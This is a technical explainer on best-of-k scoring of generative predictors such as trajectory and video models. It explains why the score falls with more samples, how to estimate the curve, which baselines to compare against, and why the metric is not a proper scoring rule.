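# Best-of-k evaluation of generative predictors: what a score that rises with more samples shows

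## What best-of-k scoring is and why it was adopted

Best-of-k evaluation scores generative predictors, which are models that can give many different answers to the same question. Such a model might produce several possible paths for a pedestrian, several continuations of a video clip, or several programs for one coding task. The evaluator draws k outputs for each input, measures how far each is from what actually happened, and keeps only the smallest distance. The best-of-k score is the average of these smallest distances over a test set. Computer vision researchers began using it around 2016, and it is now the usual way to rank models that forecast the motion of people and vehicles. Language model researchers use a similar pass-or-fail score, pass@k, for code and mathematics.

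The usual alternative to best-of-k scoring measures the distance between one prediction and the truth. It works well only when the input determines the outcome.

### The trouble with scoring one prediction

Suppose that 90% of the cars reaching a junction turn right and 10% go straight, and that nothing in a car's approach shows which it will do. Four seconds later, a car that turned is 20 metres from where it would have been had it gone straight. The test data contain many approaches to this junction, each with one recorded car. For each approach, the evaluator compares predictions with the path the recorded car took, which is called the reference.

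A deterministic predictor gives one fixed output for each input. If it is trained to minimise average squared error, its best prediction is the mean of the possible outcomes. Here the mean is a point 2 metres from where the turning cars end up and 18 metres from where the others do, and no car ever goes there. Yet predicting this point gives an expected squared error of 0.9 × 2² + 0.1 × 18² = 36, which is lower than the 40 from always predicting the right turn.

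A model that has learned the junction perfectly gives a 90% probability to turning right and 10% to going straight. These probabilities over the possible outcomes for an input are its predictive distribution, and each output is a random draw from it. A single draw disagrees with the recorded car with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, and each disagreement has a squared error of 20² = 400. The expected squared error is therefore 72, twice that of the averaged path, which no car drives. If error is measured as plain distance instead, the perfect model and the averaged path both average 3.6 metres, while always predicting a right turn averages 2 metres.

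Trained networks do average over possible outcomes. Oprea, Martinez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *A Review on Deep Learning Techniques for Video Prediction*, explain that predicted video is blurry because, when a pixel has two equally likely values, the value halfway between them minimises squared error, even if that value is improbable. Babaeizadeh, Finn and colleagues (2017), in *Stochastic Variational Video Prediction*, showed the effect on a toy dataset in which a coloured shape starts in the centre of the frame and moves in one of eight random directions. Given only the first frame, a deterministic model trained with a squared-error objective predicted the average of all eight. In 3D reconstruction, Fan, Su and Guibas (2016), in *A Point Set Generation Network for 3D Object Reconstruction*, found that networks given an ambiguous photograph tend to predict a "mean" shape.

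The penalty on sampling also appears in real data. In *Social GAN*, Gupta, Johnson and colleagues (2018) forecast the walking paths of people in five sets of crowd footage, predicting up to 4.8 seconds ahead after observing each person for 3.2 seconds. At the longer horizon, a plain recurrent network that made one prediction per person had an average error of 0.70 metres. A version of their generative model had an average error of 0.74 metres with one random sample and 0.67 metres with the closest of 20 samples. They suggest that a single sample represents one of many plausible futures and may not be the one that happened.

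In *DESIRE*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2017) found a wider gap on KITTI, a dataset of driving scenes. Four seconds ahead, a deterministic network was off by 3.86 metres, a single random sample from a generative model by 6.16, and the closest of five random samples by 3.07. They too took the lower error with five samples as confirmation that the future has several modes. This is weaker confirmation than it sounds, because the closest of several random draws will beat a single draw whether or not the model has learned the right alternatives. The single sample was also worse than a straight-line fit (5.62 metres), so some of the gap may be plain inaccuracy.

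### The protocol

The procedure has four steps.

1. For each test input, draw k outputs from the model.
2. Measure the distance from each output to the reference.
3. Keep the smallest distance and discard the rest.
4. Average the smallest distances over all test inputs.

With M test inputs, reference $y_i$ for input $i$, and outputs $\hat{y}_i^{(1)}, \dots, \hat{y}_i^{(k)}$, the score is

$$\text{best-of-}k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\;\min_{1 \le j \le k}\; d\big(\hat{y}_i^{(j)},\, y_i\big)$$

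where $d$ is whatever distance suits the task. When the comparison measures quality instead of error, so that higher is better, the minimum becomes a maximum. Authors also write K or N for k, and the names vary even more: "minimum over N", "top-k error" and "oracle error" all refer to this calculation.

At the junction, with k = 20 and plain distance, the perfect model now scores about 0.24 metres. It effectively misses only when the car went straight and all 20 samples turned right, which happens with probability 0.1 × 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.012, and each miss gives an error of 20 metres. The deterministic predictors' scores don't change, because 20 copies of one path are no closer than one copy. "Always turn right" still scores 2 metres and the impossible path 3.6. The ranking has therefore flipped, and the model that covers both routes comes first, as the score's designers wanted.

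Step 3 requires the reference to find the smallest distance, and nobody has the reference when the model is in use. Choosing the best output by looking at the answer is called oracle selection. A self-driving car that receives 20 possible paths for the vehicle ahead cannot tell which one will be closest to the path the vehicle takes.

The DESIRE results give a rough estimate of how much the oracle lowers the error. DESIRE ranks its own samples with a learned score. Four seconds ahead on KITTI, its top-ranked path was off by 4.45 metres on average, while the closest of its five top-ranked paths was off by 2.06. At least on this measure, a user without the oracle would therefore have done better with the deterministic network, which was off by 3.86 metres. Lee and colleagues argue that a lower error is not necessarily better if the model gets it by averaging different futures, and the junction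 example supports this. Their argument counts against single-prediction error, but it doesn't make 2.06 metres an accuracy that anyone could obtain in practice.

### The forms it takes

Each field has fitted its own distance into the formula.

| Form | What the model predicts | How outputs are compared with the reference | Usual k |
|---|---|---|---|
| minADE | Path of a person or vehicle | Distance averaged over all time steps of the path | 3, 5, 10 or 20 |
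| minFDE | Path of a person or vehicle | Distance at the last time step | 3, 5, 10 or 20 |
| Best of k by image similarity | Video frames | Similarity of predicted and real frames (higher is better) | 100 |
| minMPJPE | 3D body pose | Mean distance between predicted and true joint positions, for the closest pose | No settled value; roughly 5 to 200 |
| pass@k | Computer program or mathematical answer | Probability that at least one of k attempts passes a check | 1, 10 or 100 for code |

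ADE and FDE stand for average and final displacement error. The values of k for paths are typical, according to *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (Finet, Da Silva Martins and colleagues, 2025). Image similarity for video usually means the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic measure of pixel-by-pixel error.

Current surveys define minADE in two ways. Finet and colleagues take the smallest average distance from the true path among the k predicted paths. Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, choose the predicted path whose endpoint is nearest the true endpoint and report its average distance from the true path. The second number is never lower than the first, and it is sometimes higher because the path with the nearest endpoint may not be the closest on average.

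pass@k is the odd one out, because a program either passes its tests or fails them and there is no "closest" attempt to speak of. It also has no single reference, since any program that passes will do.

### How the score came into use

Walker, Doersch and colleagues (2016) made early use of best-of-k as a test score in *An Uncertain Future*. Their model predicted from one still photograph how every pixel would move over the next second. A woman in the middle of a squat might be on her way up or down, and they saw that simple distance to the truth would favour a prediction in between, "which is not necessarily sensible in itself".

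They first measured likelihood, the probability density that a model assigns to the true outcome. In many ways this is the more natural measure for a probabilistic model, but it was awkward to compute. Their model could only produce samples, so they had to estimate the density from 800 samples per image in a space of 3,200 dimensions. Their model scored 11,082 and a deterministic one scored 11,463 (lower is better), and they conceded that such figures may be difficult to interpret. So they added a second measure, the distance from the truth to the best of n samples, averaged over images.

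To keep the comparison fair, they gave every model exactly n samples. For the deterministic model, they drew these from a normal distribution centred on its single output. The deterministic model won with one sample, having been trained on the same distance used for scoring, but their own model won with more than a few.

The name "Min-of-N" comes from Fan and colleagues, who were generating 3D point clouds from single images. They used the minimum for training, with no thought of a benchmark: their network made n guesses at the shape, and the training signal came only from the closest one. The idea was that at least one guess should land near the truth, and n = 2 was already enough to get varied shapes out of the network. (Training with the minimum is a different matter from scoring with it, and the two together cause trouble when researchers compare models.)

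Researchers began using best-of-k scoring for road traffic and video prediction in 2017. For traffic, Lee and colleagues reported the oracle error across up to 50 sampled paths and noted its similarity to the earlier measure for pixel motion. Finet and colleagues credit them with introducing minADE and minFDE. For video, Babaeizadeh and colleagues drew 100 predictions for each test clip and kept the one most similar to the real continuation.

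They also gave the clearest account of the score's purpose, which is to find out whether the range of futures that the model captures includes the true one. Ordinary similarity scores don't measure this, because a model with more varied outputs does not necessarily do better on average. On footage of a robot arm pushing objects, without the arm's commands as input, three samples were enough on average for the best one to beat a deterministic model.

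A model might reach the truth by scattering its guesses at random, but Babaeizadeh and colleagues had some evidence against this for video. They compared their model with a rival whose videos were noisier, gave both 100 tries on 256 test clips, and found that the extra noise did not improve the rival's best sample. Random pixel noise almost never matches a real future. The result is much less reassuring for a path across a pavement, which is a short list of coordinates that 20 scattered guesses can cover fairly well. Babaeizadeh and colleagues also called the measure imperfect and suitable only alongside a visual check of the videos. In one of their examples, the sample with the lowest similarity score was of relatively high quality but showed a man spinning in his chair, which he had not done in the recording.

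*Social GAN* then brought the practice to pedestrian forecasting. It drew 20 samples per person at test time and used the minimum error as both training objective and score. In *Analyzing the Variety Loss in the Context of Probabilistic Trajectory Prediction*, Thiede and Brahma (2019) cited several trajectory papers that used the method as a benchmark, along with variants in depth estimation, 3D reconstruction and activity prediction. They found no theoretical analysis of the method.

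Convenience explains much of this spread. A path of T time steps on flat ground has 2T coordinates, and Thiede and Brahma judged that estimating a likelihood from samples in that many dimensions is infeasible except for very short paths. The best-of-k score needs only samples and a distance measure, so it works for any kind of generative model, and it is expressed in metres. It also needs only one recorded outcome per input, which is all that most datasets have. Street footage, for example, records only the path each pedestrian took.

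Best-of-k scoring is still widely used. Finet and colleagues, who surveyed work on pedestrian forecasting from 2020 to 2025, write that minADE and minFDE "remain the dominant evaluation tools", though they consider them insufficient on their own. Wang and colleagues list both among the standard accuracy measures for motion prediction, along with newer variants that add a penalty when the model gave its closest path a low probability. Some recent work reports other figures alongside the minimum. *Frozen Forecasting* (2025) draws 10 samples per example from a diffusion model, which generates samples by removing noise step by step, and reports the mean, minimum and maximum of each measure. It also compares the whole set of forecasts with the whole set of real outcomes, which a best-of-k score does not do.

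## Why the score improves as k grows

A best-of-k score improves with k for any predictor, good or bad, whose outputs vary. Suppose an evaluator has drawn 20 outputs for one input and recorded the smallest distance to the reference. A 21st output reduces that distance if it lands closer and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

The average over many draws obeys the same rule, and a short formula gives its size. Take one reference and let F(r) be the probability that a single output lands within distance r of it. One output misses by more than r with probability 1 − F(r), so k independent outputs all miss by more than r with probability (1 − F(r))^k. The average of any distance equals the integral, over r, of the probability that the distance exceeds r. The expected best-of-k error is therefore

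$$E_k = \int_0^\infty \big(1 - F(r)\big)^k \, dr$$

Since 1 − F(r) lies between 0 and 1, a higher power can only make it smaller, so the expected error cannot rise with k. This holds for each reference and therefore for the average over a test set. (pass@k grows for the same reason, with "passes the check" in place of "lands within r".)

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) use the squared-distance version of this formula in *A Strictly Proper Scoring-Rule Theory for Calibrating Stochastic Car-Following Models*. They study simulators of how one driver follows another. Some researchers fit these simulators to data by keeping only the closest of N simulated runs. An earlier account of that method treated the random seed as one more thing to optimise, but Zhou and colleagues argue that the winning seed is not a lasting feature of the simulator and that searching more seeds only makes a chance match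 more likely.

Going from k to k + 1 outputs lowers the expected error by the integral of F(r)(1 − F(r))^k. This reduction is zero only if every output is equally far from the reference, as with a deterministic predictor. It shrinks as k grows, so the first few extra samples help most. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) proves the corresponding result for maxima, that the best of N noisy estimates of skill is higher on average than a single estimate if and only if the estimates vary.

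The guarantee that extra samples cannot worsen the score holds only when the score is the smallest distance among the samples. One definition of minADE instead scores the path whose endpoint is nearest the true endpoint. Under that definition, the reported error rises if an extra sample ends closer to the true endpoint than any earlier sample but follows a worse route.

### A worked example

Suppose the outcome is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and the input gives no information about it. One predictor samples from this distribution, and another always guesses 0.5.

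The sampler's expected error comes from counting gaps. The k samples and the reference make k + 1 random points, which cut the interval into k + 2 gaps with an average length of 1/(k + 2). With probability 2/(k + 1) the reference is the leftmost or rightmost point, and its nearest sample is one gap away. Otherwise it has a sample on each side, and the smaller of the two gaps averages 1/(2(k + 2)). Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives

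$$E_k = \frac{k+3}{2(k+1)(k+2)}$$

| k | Sampler of the true distribution | Fixed guess of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.208 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.095 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.025 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.25 |

The sampler scores worse than the predictor it is compared with at k = 1 and better from k = 2 onwards. Its error falls 67-fold between k = 1 and k = 100, even though the model stays the same and has no information about where any particular outcome will land.

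### Where the error ends up

Shahroudi, Lepson and Kull (2024), in *Evaluation of Trajectory Distribution Predictions with Energy Score*, proved that the error goes to zero as k grows if the support of the predictive distribution contains the support of the true one. A distribution's support is, roughly, the set of outcomes it can produce. They proved this for the error averaged over the L closest samples, with L fixed, so the limit is the same whether the score uses the best sample or the best three.

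If the model has any chance of producing a sample within r of the reference, F(r) is above zero, and the probability that all k samples miss, (1 − F(r))^k, approaches zero as k grows. The size of F(r) affects only how quickly this happens.

If a model reverses the probabilities at the junction, giving turning right 10% and going straight 90% when the true figures are 90% and 10%, its expected error is 16.4 metres with one sample, 2.2 metres with 20 and half a millimetre with 100. A model that always predicts a right turn has an expected error of 2 metres for any k, so the reversed model scores better from k = 21 onwards.

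Zhou and colleagues analyse the case where outcomes and predictions both follow normal distributions with the same mean. As k grows, the expected error goes to zero for a model with any spread, even the wrong amount, but stays constant for a model with none. No single k is large enough to bring the error near zero for every model, because a model with a narrower spread needs more samples to reach outlying outcomes.

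Not every score improves as k grows. The expected energy score, for instance, is the same for any number of samples if the evaluator uses an unbiased estimator.

### How fast it falls

The speed depends mainly on how many dimensions the outcome has. Bhattacharyya and Chakrabarti (2003), in *The Mean Distance to the n-th Neighbour in a Uniform Distribution*, give a rough argument before deriving the exact result. Scatter k points at random in a region with a volume of 1. Each point has about 1/k of the volume to itself, and in d dimensions a block of that volume is about k^(−1/d) wide. The nearest point should therefore be about that far away. Their exact formula has the same dependence on k when k is large:

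$$E_k \approx C \, k^{-1/d}$$

Here C is a constant that does not depend on k. Halving the error takes 2^d times as many samples, which is twice as many for d = 1, four times for d = 2 and 1,024 times for d = 10. In the one-dimensional uniform example, the error falls fivefold, from 0.025 to 0.005, when k goes from 20 to 100.

Zhou and colleagues prove the matching law for squared error, which is that the squared error of the closest run shrinks like k^(−2/d). The law requires the predictive distribution to have wide enough tails and a positive, continuous density around almost every true outcome. In their example with normal distributions, d times the variance of the predictions must exceed twice the variance of the outcomes. If the predictions are narrower than that, rare outcomes that the samples seldom reach dominate the average error, and it falls more slowly than k^(−2/d).

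The exponent contains nothing about the model's probabilities. Two models that both meet these conditions will have the same slope at large k, even if one is well calibrated and the other isn't, and their scores will differ by a constant factor. (The distribution with the smallest constant is not the true one.)

In real data, d is an effective number of dimensions, smaller than the number of coordinates. A pedestrian's path over 12 time steps has 24 coordinates, but speed and heading determine most of it. A reasonable working definition of d is the number of directions in which outcomes vary by more than the current error. As the error falls, finer variation starts to count, so d can rise, which flattens the curve.

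In high dimensions, the law applies only with far more samples than any evaluation uses. For a path of 1,200 time steps, Zhou and colleagues calculate that 2,000 samples would change the nearest-neighbour distance by a factor of only 1.006. The improvement that does occur comes from luck, because distances to the reference vary somewhat between runs, and the smallest of k distances is below the average by an amount that grows like the square root of log k.

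### Reading a best-of-k curve

A plot of the score against k is more informative than the score at any single k, but each part of the curve has more than one possible explanation.

**The value at k = 1** is the error a user should expect from a single random output. For squared distance, Zhou and colleagues show that it is the sum of the squared gap between the average prediction and the average outcome, the variance of the predictions, and the variance of the outcomes. For the perfect model of the junction, these terms are 0, 36 and 36, which add up to the 72 found earlier. For the averaged path, they are 0, 0 and 36. A high value at k = 1 may therefore come from predictions centred in the wrong place, or from predictions that vary as much as the real outcomes do.

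**A plateau** above zero means that the model cannot produce some of the true outcomes. Its height is the average distance from the reference to the closest output the model can produce. A deterministic predictor is on its plateau from k = 1. But a curve can also look flat because the model gives an outcome a tiny probability. Suppose a model of the junction predicts going straight in one of every 1,000 samples on average, and a right turn in the rest. Its expected error is 1.96 metres at k = 20, 1.81 at k = 100 and 0.74 at k = 1,000. On a chart that stops at k = 20, its curve would be hard to tell from that of a model that never predicts going straight.

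If the growth law holds, the slope on a log-log plot is −1/d. A steep slope means that extra samples quickly cover the remaining possibilities. Two common causes of a shallow slope are outcomes that vary in many directions and samples that hardly differ from one another.

The two trajectory papers described earlier show the difference. DESIRE's error on driving scenes fell from 6.16 metres with one random sample to 3.07 with five. If the growth law applied, that would imply about 2.3 dimensions, which is plausible for a car that can vary its speed and its turn. Social GAN's error fell only from 0.74 to 0.67 metres with 20 times as many samples, which would imply 30 dimensions. The path has only 24 coordinates, so the likelier explanation is that the samples were too similar. Each estimate uses only two points and is very rough, but the comparison is enough to raise doubts about Social GAN's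 sample diversity.

### The curve for video prediction

Babaeizadeh and colleagues built SV2P by adding random variables to an existing deterministic video network, so that each random draw produces a different future. Both networks saw two frames of each clip and predicted the next ten. On footage of a robot arm, they plotted the quality of SV2P's best sample for several values of k. It rose with each increase, and three samples were enough to beat the deterministic network.

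SV2P overtakes the deterministic network at three samples, the same kind of crossing as in the uniform example, but in real data. The deterministic network predicts a blurred arm, which averages the possible outcomes, so it does well against a single sample but cannot improve with more. SV2P is built on the same network, so most of the difference comes from the added randomness. Winning with three samples is also better evidence than winning with 100, because a model must put a fair share of its samples near the truth to do it.

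The paper's main comparisons nonetheless used the best of 100 samples for the stochastic models and one output from the deterministic network. The stochastic models had already overtaken the deterministic network with far fewer samples, and the size of the gap at 100 reflects the number of samples as well as the quality of the model.

### Building the whole curve from one set of samples

An evaluator who has drawn n outputs per input can compute the curve for every k up to n without drawing any more. Sort the n errors for an input from smallest to largest, $e_{(1)} \le \dots \le e_{(n)}$. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k of them, where C(n, k) is the binomial coefficient. The error $e_{(j)}$ is the smallest of the chosen set when the other k − 1 all come from the n − j errors ranked after it. Averaging over every possible choice gives

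$$\hat{E}_k = \sum_{j=1}^{n-k+1} \frac{\binom{n-j}{k-1}}{\binom{n}{k}} \; e_{(j)}$$

Suppose four samples have errors of 1, 2, 4 and 9 metres. At k = 1 the estimate is their mean, 4 metres. At k = 2 the errors have weights of 3/6, 2/6, 1/6 and 0, which gives 1.83 metres. At k = 3 the estimate is 1.25 metres, and at k = 4 it is the smallest error, 1 metre. The score at each k is the average of these estimates over the test inputs.

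*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) derives the version of this formula for maxima and proves that it is unbiased. The paper estimates the expected score of the best model after n rounds of tuning, and the formula above adapts its result to errors, where the best value is the minimum. The formula makes better use of the samples than the usual practice in trajectory papers, which is to estimate the expected minimum from a single group of N draws per input, as Thiede and Brahma note.

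Picking k of the n errors at random with replacement and averaging the minimum gives an estimate biased towards worse scores. Tang and colleagues showed this bias after Dodge and colleagues had used the equivalent method for maxima in an earlier paper. The same error can be picked twice, so the k picks tend to contain fewer different values than k fresh draws would. In the four-sample example, this method gives 2.38 metres at k = 2 instead of 1.83.

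*Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021) compares the estimators by mean squared error, which counts random scatter as well as bias, and notes that statisticians have a long tradition of preferring biased estimators. For a best-of-k curve, the unbiased version still looks better, because averaging over thousands of test inputs shrinks the scatter but not a bias that has the same direction on every input.

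Error bars on a best-of-k score can be unreliable if they come from bootstrapping the draws, which means recomputing the score on many random resamples of them. Tang and colleagues did this with 50 draws, building intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time. That rate had dropped to about 70% by the time they were estimating the best of 20. This happens because a resample can't include anything better than the best draw already made, and the best-of-k score depends on how good the rare best draws are.

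It is better to resample the test inputs, keeping each input's n errors together. Each input then contributes an independent estimate, and the variation between these estimates already includes the randomness of the model's draws. If several inputs come from one recording, the evaluator should resample whole recordings, because neighbouring clips resemble each other. To compare two models, the evaluator can take the difference between them on each input and resample those differences. These intervals do not cover variation between training runs, and measuring that requires training the model again.

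### What a copy of the present already scores

Since the score falls with k for almost any model, a low score needs a baseline for comparison. The simplest candidate is a persistence baseline, which predicts that nothing changes. Weather and river forecasters have long used it, and video researchers have known for years that it can be hard to beat. *Decomposing Motion and Content for Natural Video Sequence Prediction* (2017) reports that copying the last observed frame did better overall than the paper's own network on UCF101, a collection of human action clips. Many of the clips contain very little motion, so a copy is nearly perfect on them.

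Two papers from November 2026 found that the same check is missing from much current work on world models, which are networks that predict how a scene, or an internal representation of it, will change. *Persistence Floors* (Surazhsky, Elovici and Brafman, 2026) tested four released models with the models' own code, measuring the share of variance explained, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average. Copying the previous representation scored above 0.5 in 28 of 38 combinations of model, environment and way of reading the score. On one reading for the model DINO-WM, copying scored between 0.946 and 0.984.

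They recommend reporting the *lift*, which measures how much of the distance between the copy and a perfect score the model has covered:

$$\text{lift} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{copy's score}}{\text{perfect score} - \text{copy's score}}$$

A lift of 0 means the model does no better than copying, and a negative lift means it does worse. All four released models beat copying on every reading of their visual predictions, and DINO-WM's lift was between 0.74 and 1.00.

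The DINO-WM paper compares its model with four others on a simulated block-pushing task, using LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look (lower is better). Copying the previous frame scores 0.035. DINO-WM scores 0.007, and the four others score from 0.039 to 0.063, all worse than the copy. Surazhsky and colleagues caution that noise in a single validation batch could explain the gap between the copy and the closest of the four. They also can't tell whether the weaker models predict badly or just turn their predictions into poor images.

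In their most striking case, a trained model explained 95.6% of the variance in a simulated agent's own state, while copying the previous state explained 97.9%, so the lift was −1.12. They have not found the cause and do not rule out a fault in their own test code for that environment. Of the 20 recent papers they also checked, 14 report a prediction-quality number, and 11 of those give no trivial baseline.

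*Prediction or Persistence?* (Maheshwari, 2026) tested models on 27,000 trials with first-person household video. In each trial, a model had to pick the true continuation of a clip from 11 candidates taken from the same video, so guessing would be right 9.1% of the time. For each model, the control was the same model with its predictor switched off, which picks the candidate that most resembles the clip just seen.

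The two sizes of V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta, chose correctly 43.7% and 42.4% of the time, over four times the chance rate. With the predictor off, the figure was still 39.6%, so the predictor added only about 4 and 3 percentage points. On identical trials, V-JEPA 2.1 scored 44.4% without its predictor and 73.6% with it, a gain of 29 points. DINO-WM scored 13.6% and its control 31.5%, but Maheshwari treats the size of that gap as illustrative because DINO-WM expects robot actions as input and the household videos contain none. That mismatch does not explain why the smaller V-JEPA 2 model also did worse than copying on one-second predictions, scoring 45.2% against 50.0%.

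Both papers computed their intervals by resampling whole recordings. Maheshwari's widest interval became 2.12 times as wide once he allowed for clips coming from the same video. Surazhsky and colleagues scored 1,024 clips but had only 21 episodes for the block-pushing task, so the intervals there rest on little data.

### The baseline that matches best-of-k

Neither of these papers uses best-of-k scoring, and a plain copy is too weak a baseline for it. A copy is the same every time, so its error does not change with k, while a model with random outputs improves automatically as k grows. In the uniform example, the fixed guess of 0.5 corresponds to the copy. At k = 20 the sampler has a lift of 0.90 over that guess, all of it from having 20 different tries, since the sampler has learned nothing about any individual case.

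The matching control is the copy with random noise added, sampled k times and scored by the same rule. It gets as many tries as the model and can also spread them out, so the remaining difference in score shows whether the model places its samples better than random noise around the present does. Neither of the November 2026 papers adds noise to its copy, so this control is inferred from how the score works and is not an established practice in work on world models.

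Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019) provide a close precedent in pedestrian forecasting. In *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, they used a model that assumes each person will keep walking at their latest speed and in their latest direction, so velocity persists instead of position. Its average error over five scenes was 0.39 metres. They then generated 20 paths by adding random noise to the direction, with a standard deviation of 25 degrees, and scored the closest one.

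| Predictor | Tries | Average error (m) | Error at the end of the path (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 1 | 0.39 | 0.83 |
| Constant velocity with random direction | 20 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Social GAN | 20 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| SoPhie (a generative model that also uses images of the scene) | 20 | 0.54 | 1.15 |

Social GAN has a lift of 0.18 over the plain baseline, which suggests that it learned something, but a lift of −0.14 over the noisy baseline, which would lead most readers to the opposite conclusion. Only the comparison with the noisy baseline gives both predictors 20 tries.

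Social GAN beat the noisy baseline on three of the five scenes, by 0.03 to 0.08 metres, and lost by more on the other two. The largest gap was on the Hotel scene, where most people walk at right angles to the usual direction in the training scenes. Schöller and colleagues argue that the networks had learned directions of travel that did not carry over. The average best-of-20 score could not separate what Social GAN had learned from what random directions supply, so the result doesn't show that it learned nothing. The same five scenes remain the main benchmark for pedestrian forecasting, according to Finet and colleagues, so the noisy baseline is easy to include in new work.

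The noise has to suit the problem. For a path, a random direction and perhaps a random speed are enough, because a few numbers describe most of what can happen. For video, adding noise to each pixel would be a poor control, because even a small colour frame of 64 × 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers, and the growth law implies that 100 random tries in that many dimensions don't get meaningfully closer to the truth. The noise should change the movement instead, for example by shifting the copied frame, or the objects in it, by a random amount.

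The amount of noise added to the copy also matters. If there is too little, the 20 tries are nearly identical and the baseline is almost as weak as a plain copy, while too much puts most of the tries far from the truth. For a fair comparison, the evaluator would choose the amount on separate data, at the same k as the final test, and then plot the model's curve and the noisy copy's curve together.

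## Which predictive distribution earns the best score

The best amount of noise for a noisy copy depends on k, and so does the best amount of spread for any other forecast. Even if a forecaster knows the true probabilities at the junction, reporting them gives the lowest possible best-of-k error only when k = 2.

### Playing to win at the junction

The forecaster announces a probability p of a right turn, whose true value is 0.9, and the evaluator draws k independent samples from that forecast. If the car turned right, all k samples miss it with probability (1 − p)^k. If it went straight, they all miss with probability p^k. The overall chance of a miss is

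$$\text{miss}(p) = 0.9\,(1-p)^k + 0.1\,p^k$$

The two routes end 20 metres apart, so the expected best-of-k error is 20 metres times this number.

Vehicle benchmarks commonly use k = 6. With six samples, the true forecast of p = 0.9 misses 5.3% of the time, for an expected error of 1.06 metres. A coin flip (p = 0.5) misses 1.6% of the time, for an expected error of 0.31 metres. Its error is less than a third as large, even though it uses no information about how often cars turn. The best choice is p = 0.61, which misses 0.8% of the time.

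The best p comes from setting the derivative of the miss rate to zero. This gives 0.1p^(k−1) = 0.9(1 − p)^(k−1), or

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = 9^{1/(k-1)}$$

At k = 2 the right side is 9, which is the true ratio of right turns to straight cars. For larger k it is a root of 9, and the root shrinks towards 1. (At k = 1 the miss rate is a straight line in p, and the best choice is to predict a right turn every time.)

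| k | Best p | Misses at best p | Misses at the true p = 0.9 | Misses at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% | 18% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.90 | 9.0% | 9.0% | 25% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 5.6% | 7.4% | 12.5% |
| 6 | 0.61 | 0.8% | 5.3% | 1.6% |
| 20 | 0.53 | 0.00006% | 1.2% | 0.0001% |

The coin flip overtakes the true forecast at k = 4 because a sample improves the score only if all the others miss. With six samples, the true forecast sends an average of 5.4 to the right. One is enough to cover the cars that turn right, and the rest would improve the score more on the other route.

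All of this assumes that the k outputs are random draws. A forecaster who can choose the outputs will submit one path for each route and never miss, whatever the probabilities are. Knoche, de Geus and Leibe (2026), in *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting*, apply this to driving benchmarks, where a model submits six paths per vehicle. They first train the model to predict the distribution accurately, then optimise the submission. For minFDE, they draw many endpoints from the model and adjust six others to minimise the average distance from a drawn endpoint to the nearest of the six.

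The best six paths to submit depend on the metric. According to Knoche and colleagues, minFDE favours several paths close together on the main route, while the miss rate, which counts how often no path ends inside a window around the true endpoint, favours paths that are far apart. With a separate submission rule for each metric, their model reached state-of-the-art results on every metric of the Waymo motion prediction benchmark. So accurate probabilities help a model score well, but only if a further step converts them into a set of outputs that suits the metric. Most generative models are scored by plain sampling, which has no such step.

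### The two-outcome case in general

Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse one. Shahroudi and colleagues asked whether best-of-k error qualifies. They worked out the case of an outcome that either happens, with probability q, or doesn't, and found that the answer depends on k:

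- At k = 1, the best forecast is certainty. It is p = 1 if q is above one half and p = 0 if q is below.
- At k = 2, the best forecast is p = q and nothing else, so the score is strictly proper.
- At k = 3 or more, the best forecast lies between q and one half, unless q is exactly one half.
- As k goes to infinity, the best forecast approaches one half for any q strictly between 0 and 1.

The junction formula agrees with each of these once q/(1 − q) replaces the 9. A single counterexample proves a scoring rule improper, so the two-outcome case shows that best-of-k is improper in general. Shahroudi and colleagues prove the same for the average of the two closest samples. For normally distributed outcomes, they also analyze the average error over all samples, which has the same expected value as the k = 1 score. A forecast that puts all its probability on the mean has an expected error of 0.80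 standard deviations, compared with 1.13 for the true distribution.

At k = 2, the true forecast is guaranteed to score best only when there are two possible outcomes, so k = 2 is not a general solution. Suppose there are three routes that end 20 metres from each other, and cars take them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. The forecast that scores best with two samples is then 67%, 33% and 0%. Both of its samples miss the route taken 30% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the true forecast. With only two samples, probability placed on the rarest route lowers the miss rate less than probability placed on the other two. At k = 6 the best forecast is 44%, 36% and 20%, which is flatter than the truth.

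The best-scoring forecast gives likely outcomes too much probability when there are few tries relative to the number of possible outcomes, and too little when there are many. The same happens when outcomes vary continuously, with the number of dimensions taking the place of the number of routes.

### The square root of the truth

Suppose now that the outcome is a number on a line, such as how far along a road a car gets. Write q(y) for the true probability density of outcome y and p(y) for the forecast's density. Near y, the k samples have a density of about k·p(y) per unit of length, so the nearest one is roughly 1/(2k·p(y)) away. The expected best-of-k error is the average of this over the true outcomes:

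$$E_k \approx \frac{1}{2k}\int \frac{q(y)}{p(y)}\,dy$$

The forecast density p must integrate to 1, so adding probability at one outcome means removing it from others. Adding a little probability at y reduces the error at a rate proportional to q(y)/p(y)², where q is the true density. At the optimum this rate must be the same everywhere, because otherwise moving probability to where the rate is higher would reduce the error further. So p(y)² is proportional to q(y), and the best-scoring forecast is proportional to the square root of the true density.

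Thiede and Brahma proved this theorem in 2019. The best-scoring forecast is too flat because its density is proportional to the square root of the true density. Where the true density is 100 times lower than at its peak, the forecast density is only 10 times lower. If the true distribution is normal, the best-scoring forecast is also normal, with 1.41 times the standard deviation.

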